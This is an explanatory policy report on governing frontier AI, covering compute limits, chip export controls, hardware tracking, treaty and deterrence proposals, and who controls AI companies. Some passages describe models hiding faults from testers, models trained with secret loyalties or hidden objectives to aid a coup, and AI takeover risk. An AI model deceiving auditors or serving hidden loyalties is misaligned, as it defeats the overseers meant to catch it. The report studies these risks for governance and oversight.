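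This is a strong objection to a pause that covers only large training runs, as the 2023 letter proposed. It is weaker against a waiting period, since companies could keep training models in the meantime, and against a cap on research computing, which would also slow work on algorithms. A permanent ban avoids the problem only while it lasts, and if it collapsed after ten years, the jump in capability could be enormous.

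### Who would gain from slower development?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". On the same day as the essay, Sacks objected to a safety threshold of 10^25 operations, which he said was about a hundredth of the compute of leading models. He argued that the threshold would burden small developers and help rich ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

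The threshold is probably closer to the frontier than Sacks suggests, since Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. Sacks's concern about costs is still reasonable, and lawmakers could address it by exempting small developers from the expensive rules, as Anthropic proposed in June.

The charge fits the waiting period poorly. Only a company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait, so the rule would mostly slow the leaders and give smaller rivals a chance to catch up. A general freeze would be more suspicious, because it could preserve the leaders' advantage. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger safety laws in most areas and opposes weakening companies' liability. A company trying to use federal rules to protect itself would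 be unlikely to ask for either, although Anthropic's leaked October draft would have limited what states could do.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic means to slow down at all. After an earlier Anthropic proposal for global coordination, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The company's recent delays are some evidence against this, but they are too short to settle the question.

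Sacks's preferred remedy, product liability, works well when a victim can identify the cause of the harm and the company can afford to pay. It gives companies a reason to take care without requiring officials to approve each model. It is poorly suited to a catastrophe that would cost more than any company is worth, or leave nobody to sue. Amodei therefore wants both liability and regulation, which makes more sense than either alone.

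### How would anyone know that slowing down had worked?

If a company waits 90 days and nothing goes wrong, the wait may have prevented a disaster or achieved nothing. Comparing models of similar capability would give better evidence. Newer models can usually do more damage, so a count of incidents by year would mix up the effects of better safety work and greater capability.

Outside evaluators could give each model secret tests at the start and end of its wait to measure how often it breaks rules when it has the chance. They could also stage attacks to see how quickly the company's monitors raise an alarm. If companies could reliably catch bad behaviour within minutes instead of the nine days OpenAI took in July, even with more capable models, that would be strong evidence that the wait had been useful.

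The testers need testing too. An evaluator could secretly plant faults in a copy of a model and see how many the company's staff find. If they find 18 of 20 planted faults and 45 real ones, a simple estimate is that there are 50 real faults in all and five remain:

45 ÷ (18/20) = 50

This works only if the real faults are about as easy to find as the planted ones. A model that was deliberately hiding something could make the estimate much too low.

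Companies could also publish the date they found each serious problem. If testers found nearly everything in the first two weeks, a 90-day wait would be hard to defend. If they were still finding serious faults on day 60, the agency would have a good reason to extend the wait. Some problems may take that long to appear, particularly those that arise only when many agents work together or when one agent works for weeks.

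## Can the rules be enforced, at home and across borders?

Governments can control who gets AI chips much better than they can control what people do with them. They can block sales, and inspectors can count the chips in a data centre they know about. But nobody can yet reliably check from a distance what those chips are computing, and a treaty between rivals would depend on such checks. Existing international agreements avoid the problem by containing very few commitments that anyone could check.

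### Why enforcement starts with chips

A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power to train a frontier model. Data and algorithms are information, so people can easily copy and hide them. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects, and a frontier model needs thousands of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of using hardware to enforce AI rules. Ansari explains that regulators favour regulating chips because large clusters use enough electricity to be noticed, governments can keep chips from particular buyers, and the amount of computing is measurable.

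Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. To finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), a developer would need:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

With cooling and other equipment, those chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 American homes. Newer chips would need less power. An electricity meter or an infrared image could reveal a site of that size, but neither could show whether the chips were training a model or simulating the climate.

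The supply of advanced chips is easy to restrict because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan leads, and Samsung and Intel are its only close rivals. All three depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

### Which tools work now?

Ansari rates each tool by how close it is to working:

| Tool | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Usable now | Smuggling, and renting chips abroad |
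| Cloud companies refusing customers | Usable now | Customers can go elsewhere or buy their own chips |
| Inspections of data centres | Usable now | Inspectors have to know where the site is |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide work among several companies |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | A chip may not answer |
| Meters and off-switches inside chips | Need research | The owner can tamper with the chip |
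| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | Nobody has built a prototype |

"Usable now" means that a working version exists. It doesn't mean the tool would defeat a determined government.

### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls apply at the point of sale, and officials are much less able to see where a chip goes afterwards.

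Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, most likely around 140,000. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). That would buy some 80,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, though servers contain other expensive parts and the charges may not hold up in court.

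Ansari, by contrast, cites an assessment that smuggling has been relatively small. Both views can be right, because a hundred thousand chips is a small fraction of the millions Nvidia sells but about three times as many as a developer needs for the 10^26 run.

Strict controls can also backfire. Ansari describes a game-theory model in which very tight controls push the rival country to develop its own chips sooner, while loose ones let smuggling continue. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and experts disagree about how far behind it is.

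### How large is the US–China compute gap?

On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

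A training run that took Colossus 2 three months would take the Huawei site about three and a half years. This gap is good evidence that a shortage of chips limits the size of China's biggest projects, which is the aim of the export controls.

The 7% estimate compares one Chinese site with one American site, so it doesn't measure either country's total computing power. Chinese companies have other data centres and can rent chips abroad. The estimate also doesn't measure the quality of Chinese models, which Epoch AI put only seven months behind in January. Some frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If Colossus 2 were equal to a million H100s, a site with 7% of its capacity could do a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six weeks.

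### Checks by cloud companies

Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, which already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. These records could help a regulator find unreported training runs. In one test that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. The customers in that test weren't trying to disguise their work, and no one has systematically tested the method on customers who are.

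A customer can also spread a large job across several cloud companies. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A developer could in theory divide that into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP, each too small to attract attention. Cloud companies would have to share information to notice the pattern, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy.

The largest developers often run their own data centres, so no independent cloud company sees what they do there. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the UK have relied on developers to report their own compute figures. A government can still enforce rules fairly well at home, because it can demand records, question staff under oath and prosecute people who lie. Embedded evaluators could help it check a rule such as Amodei's proposed waiting period, but none of these methods works on a company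 in a rival country.

### Checking where a chip is

A government could detect smuggling by checking whether a chip is still where its buyer said it would be. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the reply sets a maximum distance:

d = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and t is the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

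This is one of the cheaper tools. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take only a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. H100 chips already have a secure area that could respond to the queries. A smuggler might disconnect a chip or never update its software, but if thousands of chips from one shipment didn't respond, inspectors would know where to look.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called compulsory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia representatives told him in private that the company could track its chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.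 Three security companies have also told Congress that the technology would help chip sales, but they develop location technology themselves.

### Chips that report or limit their own use

A more ambitious idea is to build the rule into the chip. A meter would count the chip's operations, and the chip would need a regularly renewed digital licence to keep working. In one design, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal speed.

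Ansari compares three ways to build such a system:

- **Many small locks.** Thousands of tiny circuits each control an essential part of the chip. Ten thousand of them would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many locks, but each one is exposed.
- **One guard.** A separate processor in a sealed case watches everything that goes into and out of the chip. It is easier to protect, but the whole system fails if someone breaks it.
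- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations to help engineers find faults. Using those counters would be cheapest and least secure.

Nobody has a working prototype of an on-chip meter fit for enforcing rules. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have a meter. If work began now, enough chips would have one between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, well after the dates when Hassabis and Legg expect AGI.

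Chips may not need perfect protection. A state laboratory could probably defeat the security on a single chip, but doing the same to thousands would be impractical. Ansari therefore recommends designs in which tampering leaves marks that an inspector can find. The more serious danger is a flaw that someone adds at the factory, because every chip would have it.

Off-switches also face a political problem. A country that depends on AI for its hospitals and banks won't want a foreign government to be able to turn that AI off. Several governments could control the switch jointly, but nobody has worked out how they would decide to use it or what would happen if one of them didn't respond.

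### Why chips may become a weaker point of control

The first problem is the number of chips already in use. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold so far had as much computing power as 15 million H100s. If governments found 99% of that capacity, the remaining 1% would equal 150,000 H100s, nearly five times as many as the 10^26 run needs. New meters and location checks won't help with old chips unless their owners cooperate.

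As training becomes more efficient, a smaller and less visible cluster can train an equally capable model. Developers may not need to keep their chips together, either. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights using computers on different continents connected by ordinary internet links. These models were far smaller than frontier ones, and nobody knows whether models trained this way will catch up.

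Finally, the American and European compute thresholds count only training, but a model can now gain a lot of ability after training by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses more compute per query.

Rules could also cover how models are used. Ansari's second paper assesses 20 tools for controlling use, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and limiting what customers can do, and finds that companies already use the basic technology for 15 of them. None would be adequate against a capable government running the model itself. These ratings depend heavily on one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

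### Where US chip legislation stands

Congress may soon tighten the controls. On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three chip measures:

| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Make businesses track their chips to prevent smuggling |
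| MATCH Act | Press US allies to stop selling China more kinds of chipmaking equipment |

The House could vote on the defence bill within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Senate and the president would then have to approve it. Its chances are good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, also backed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

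Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the bill would also require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would address a large gap, because a Chinese company can currently rent chips abroad that it isn't allowed to buy. McGuire added that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act.

The ban on Blackwell would leave another gap. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Washington still allows case-by-case sales of the H200, a chip from the previous generation. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so 32,000 of them would be enough for the 10^26 run.

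The tracking rules may take a while to have any effect. The version a House committee passed in March gave officials up to a year to require a security measure on exported chips, and let them choose among options such as location checks and "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, makes a sound objection to periodic audits in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. If a company knows when the auditors are coming, it can move the evidence first, so inspections should be random or at very short notice.

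China opposes all three measures. In July, Chow (2026) reported its objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The United States can impose export controls without China's consent, but it would need that consent to inspect Chinese data centres, and each new restriction may make consent harder to get.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted one of the most detailed proposals for an international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

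The limits depend on the size of the training run:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues propose an upper limit on training compute of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would have ruled out OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

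Governments would have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity data, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access until the chips could reliably report their own use.

A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could do 10^22 operations in about 18 days, but would need almost five years to do 10^24. The cap is therefore quite strict at today's level of efficiency. It wouldn't stay that way. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To give the same protection after three years, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one:

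16 / 3^3 ≈ 0.6

For this reason, the treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable or undermines the inspections. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could watch for violations through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the treaty and the hardest to enforce, since a researcher can develop an algorithm on paper.

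The coalition would respond to a breach with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and if those failed, with "other means" of disrupting the project. Countries outside the treaty would also face export controls. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspectors might leak secrets, and that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding limits later.

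The technical case for a treaty is strongest if it starts soon, while frontier training still needs large clusters. But strong political support may come only after a serious accident, and by then smaller clusters might be enough.

### How does this compare with nuclear safeguards?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material into weapons. It keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium, much as the AI treaty would keep accounts of chips. Both systems let an inspector compare what a country has declared with what is there.

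It is easier to set a lasting regulatory threshold for plutonium than for AI chips. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as the amount from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. No equivalent number for chips would stay valid for long. Chips also do harmless work most of the time, so finding them in a building proves much less than finding undeclared plutonium would.

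A country that broke an AI treaty could also move faster than North Korea did with nuclear weapons. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, so other countries had almost four years to stop it and failed. A government with 100,000 H100s could expel its inspectors and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. That wouldn't necessarily produce a superintelligence, but it would leave very little time for sanctions to work. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to keep the benefits of existing AI. Dismantling the chips and the factories instead would give other countries a decade or more to respond.

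Nuclear rules also require less of the great powers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their weapons while the others promised not to build any. The AI treaty would require the two leading countries to stop first.

### Deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project rather than let it gain permanent dominance, through spying and cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Because each side knows this, neither should try to gain such dominance. They call this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of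 mutual assured destruction.

| | Treaty with inspections | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Needs agreement between rivals | Yes | No, though shared red lines would help |
| How a country learns of a breach | Inspectors and intelligence | Intelligence alone |
| Response | Sanctions first, then disruption | Disruption |
| Greatest danger | Someone cheats without being caught | A mistake starts a war |

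Deterrence has the advantage of not depending on trust. But nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is obvious, while no comparable event marks when an AI project becomes intolerable. A government might strike a harmless project or hesitate too long over a dangerous one. It might also fail to find its target if the decisive advance came from a new algorithm or from smaller data centres in many places.

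The two approaches overlap because the treaty's final response could also involve disruption. Inspections would make that response less dangerous by giving governments better evidence before they acted. Sabotage without inspections is a poor substitute for a treaty, although fear of it might persuade rivals to negotiate one.

### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), and ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first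 AI crisis*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems, the White House could explain before Beijing treated it as an attack, but only if it knew about the break-in. With a delay like OpenAI's nine-day one in July, the Chinese company might call Washington before anyone there could explain what had happened. Better monitoring inside companies would make the hotline more useful.

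On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

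Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Unlike the Paris Call, the UN includes both the United States and China, but Guterres can't compel either of them to accept inspections. That same month, Trump said his government opposes "any form of robust regulation".

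### Which promises can other countries check?

| Promise | Can another country check it now? |
|---|---|
| A declared data centre has no more than an agreed number of chips | Yes, if inspectors can visit |
| There is no secret data centre of frontier size | Mostly, with satellites, electricity data and intelligence |
| Exported chips are still where the buyer said | In part; location checks could soon make this much easier |
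| No training run exceeds a compute limit | Only with continuous access to the site and its records |
| Nobody is doing banned research | Hardly at all |
| A country will report serious incidents | Only if the victim or someone else notices them |
| Companies will allow outside testing "where appropriate" | No, because nobody has defined "appropriate" |

The United States and China could begin by declaring their largest AI data centres and letting each other's inspectors visit at short notice to count chips and read electricity meters. They could do this with existing technology, and neither would have to slow its AI development or reveal its models' weights. Both would have to reveal where valuable and vulnerable sites are, which is a real drawback if they fear sabotage. In return, inspectors would gain experience and a record of where the chips are, and enforcing a later limit on training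 would require both. A year is long enough to negotiate such visits, but not to develop and install chips that can prove what they have computed.

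## Who checks the companies and governments in control?

An AI system that obeys its operators perfectly can still do great harm if they abuse it. Licensing, restricted access and secrecy reduce some risks, but they also leave a few executives and officials in control of the most capable systems. For now, those people depend on thousands of workers who can refuse an illegal order or report it. AI that could do all of those workers' jobs would weaken this check, and governments have barely begun to replace it. The most promising replacement is to divide control, so that nobody can direct the most capable systems alone.

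### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The KGB's elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Relying on many helpers also makes a plot hard to hide. If each person involved has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot with ten people stays secret about 90% of the time. With 500 people, the chance is:

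0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

If AI systems replaced 490 of those people, and neither refused orders nor told anyone, the chance would return to 90%.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence gradually as the economy stops needing them, without anyone planning it. A coup would be deliberate and could happen much faster.

### How could AI help a small group seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI more capable than people could let a tiny group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They describe three routes:

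- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Insiders at a developer train a model to serve them while it appears normal. The armed forces adopt it, and it later helps the insiders take over.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the best models to themselves and use them for planning, hacking, persuasion and designing weapons until nobody can resist them.

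Open loyalty would probably take longest, because a country would first have to hand much of its army and civil service to machines. Legislators could see that happening and object. Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, since developers use new models internally before releasing them to the public. This is not evidence that anyone plans to abuse the models.

Secret loyalty would be the hardest to detect. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth failed with only an ordinary customer's access, without the weights or the training data. An insider with time and money might hide a loyalty much better than the researchers hid their objective, so auditors would need at least as much access as the successful teams had.

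Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid their models from helping with coups, audit them for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set rules for official use of AI, supervise developers more closely and buy AI for critical work from several suppliers.

A model that refuses illegal orders is not fully under its operators' control, which seems to conflict with the aim of keeping AI obedient. The conflict is manageable if the model is allowed only to refuse. Its operators could still switch it off, and they would have to find people willing to carry out the order instead. A model that acted on its own to stop a suspected coup would be far more dangerous, because its suspicion might be wrong.

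One reader of *AI-enabled coups* replied that a human coup would make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with enormous power, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If this is right, protecting against human abuse also reduces the risk of losing control to the AI.

No known AI model could replace an army, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely it is that someone will stage a coup with AI in place of soldiers. The case for acting early is that rules against such a coup impose little burden now and would be hard to pass once someone had the power to block them.

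### A state that is too strong or too weak

A government can threaten liberty by being too weak or too strong. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) builds on the argument of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state.

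AGI could push a country out of the corridor toward a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI to watch and control everyone, or toward an "absent Leviathan", a state that can no longer govern. In the second case, companies, criminals or other private groups have gained so much power from AI that people stop relying on the state or obeying it.

Bullock and colleagues trace these changes through individual decisions, the structure of government agencies and how citizens influence their leaders. A police officer or tax inspector often has some freedom in how to apply a rule. An AI system could apply it more consistently and with less favouritism, but replacing the official with one would also remove a person who might have objected to an unjust rule.

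Inefficiency also limits what governments can do. In one case that Bullock and colleagues cite, a model correctly identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department was slow to act because it had no clear process for doing so. That kind of delay wastes public money, though it also protects people from a government that would like to investigate every critic but lacks the staff.

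Limiting the most capable AI to the state makes despotism more likely, while releasing it to everyone makes it harder for the state to keep order. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, human oversight of automated decisions, and new ways for citizens to take part in government. These measures are sensible, but nobody can measure how close a country is to despotism or to a breakdown of order.

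### One AGI project or several?

Some people want the US government to run a single AGI project. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with leaving development to several companies.

| | One government-led project | Several competing developers |
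|---|---|---|
| Security | Fewer sites to protect and more government help, but a more valuable target | More targets, and one weak company may be enough for a thief |
| Racing | No domestic rivals, but China might speed up | Pressure to cut corners, but also a reason to expose rivals' mistakes |
| Accountability | One body for Congress to supervise, probably in secret | More outside scrutiny, but responsibility is spread out |
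| Abuse | Whoever controls the project has no domestic rival | An abuser would face other developers with similar systems |

The case for one project is strongest on security. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% yearly chance of losing its weights to a thief. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them is about 23%:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

A single project would be safer even if its own risk were 20%. But having several developers protects better against abuse, because one that stays independent may be enough to expose or resist an abuser.

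The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling its chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response or try harder to steal the model weights. Politicians who had justified the project as a race would also find it hard to slow down.

Forethought is very uncertain, but concludes that a single AGI project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, but its leaders could later withdraw that permission. Competing companies, by contrast, sell access because they need the money.

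The conclusion depends partly on Forethought's view that centralising would not greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Someone who thinks reckless competition is the main danger could reasonably disagree. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of centralisation, accepts that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

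A compromise would let one public body do the pretraining and ban it from everything else, while private companies competed to turn its models into products. This would end the race to train larger models without giving one organisation the whole market. It would work only if the public body could not secretly use its own models.

Keeping several developers is the safer choice for now because it is easier to reverse. A government can require existing companies to improve their security, and it can merge them later if that fails. Breaking up a single project would be much harder once its leaders had the most capable AI in the country.

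### Safeguards for a central project

If a government centralised AGI development, the project would need strong internal controls. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a detailed set of them without taking a position on whether to centralise.

Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to approve or forbid each major step of the AGI project. One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members need Senate confirmation, with no more than three from the same party. The Energy Department can reject that board's advice, but the AGI project would have to follow its board's decisions.

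The project's technical teams would have to present evidence of safety before and after pretraining, before using a model internally, and before giving it more permissions. Two other groups would support the board, one checking whether staff followed the safety rules and the other estimating the risk of catastrophe.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, just as a Toyota worker can stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The official who carried out a pause would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt.

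Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, through a representative so that they could stay anonymous. Current law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this may be hard to prove when experts disagree about AI risk. A better law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

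These safeguards are much better suited to preventing accidents than abuse. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, not how the government should use it. A model could pass every test and then follow a president's order to spy on political opponents. A central project would therefore need a separate body to approve its most powerful uses. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power for others to study.

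A president might also remove the people doing the checking. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct in federal agencies. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

### Who controls Anthropic?

Private companies can concentrate power too. Anthropic designed its structure to keep investors from putting profit ahead of safety. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' returns against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, chooses most of the board. When the trust began, it had the right to elect a number of directors that would increase over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate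 Governance, 2023).

Anthropic changed its share structure before it went public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who can vote on what:

| Group | What it can decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove a majority of directors | Has no vote on most other shareholder matters |
| Seven co-founders | Cast 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the other directors | Can't choose the trust's directors |
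| Public shareholders | Share the remaining 49.9% | Can't outvote the founders |
| Employees | Vote on a few special matters | Have no say on most decisions through their special shares |
| Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Almost nothing through their nonvoting shares | Get a vote only where the law requires it |

The founders hold their 50.1% through a single share that belongs to their joint company. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears if the joint company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

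Based on the share counts Lichtenberg reports, the seven founders together own about 10% of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they all did, they would own about 2% of the company and still have just over half the votes.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could formally replace Dario Amodei, because it chooses most of the directors and the board can dismiss the chief executive, but its power is less certain in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the flotation, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised a similar objection about stockholders and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details.

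A vacancy can also weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October. The trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei had the deciding vote in a tie.

The trustees have relevant experience, but none of the four in office in October had built a career in AI research. They include Ben Bernanke, who used to run the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz sees them more as a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

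Formal power may not be enough in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Anthropic's trustees could face the same pressure if they dismissed a popular founder.

Outsiders can change very little at Anthropic. Under Delaware law, shareholders with large enough stakes can sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public interest, but members of the public can't, even if the company's conduct affects them. Amazon and Google have few formal rights, though they have some influence because Anthropic buys computing power from them. Only governments can impose rules that the founders have to obey.

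### Should company heads set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects to Amodei's influence over AI policy. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

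Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent without legal backing. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, many will apply to join the company. If the AI industry pays them as much as its own staff, they will depend on the industry they are checking. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed.

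The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) criticizes Amodei's June essay for relying on AI's rate of progress instead of predicting when AGI would arrive. The article argues that this made Amodei's argument harder to disprove and also suited Anthropic.

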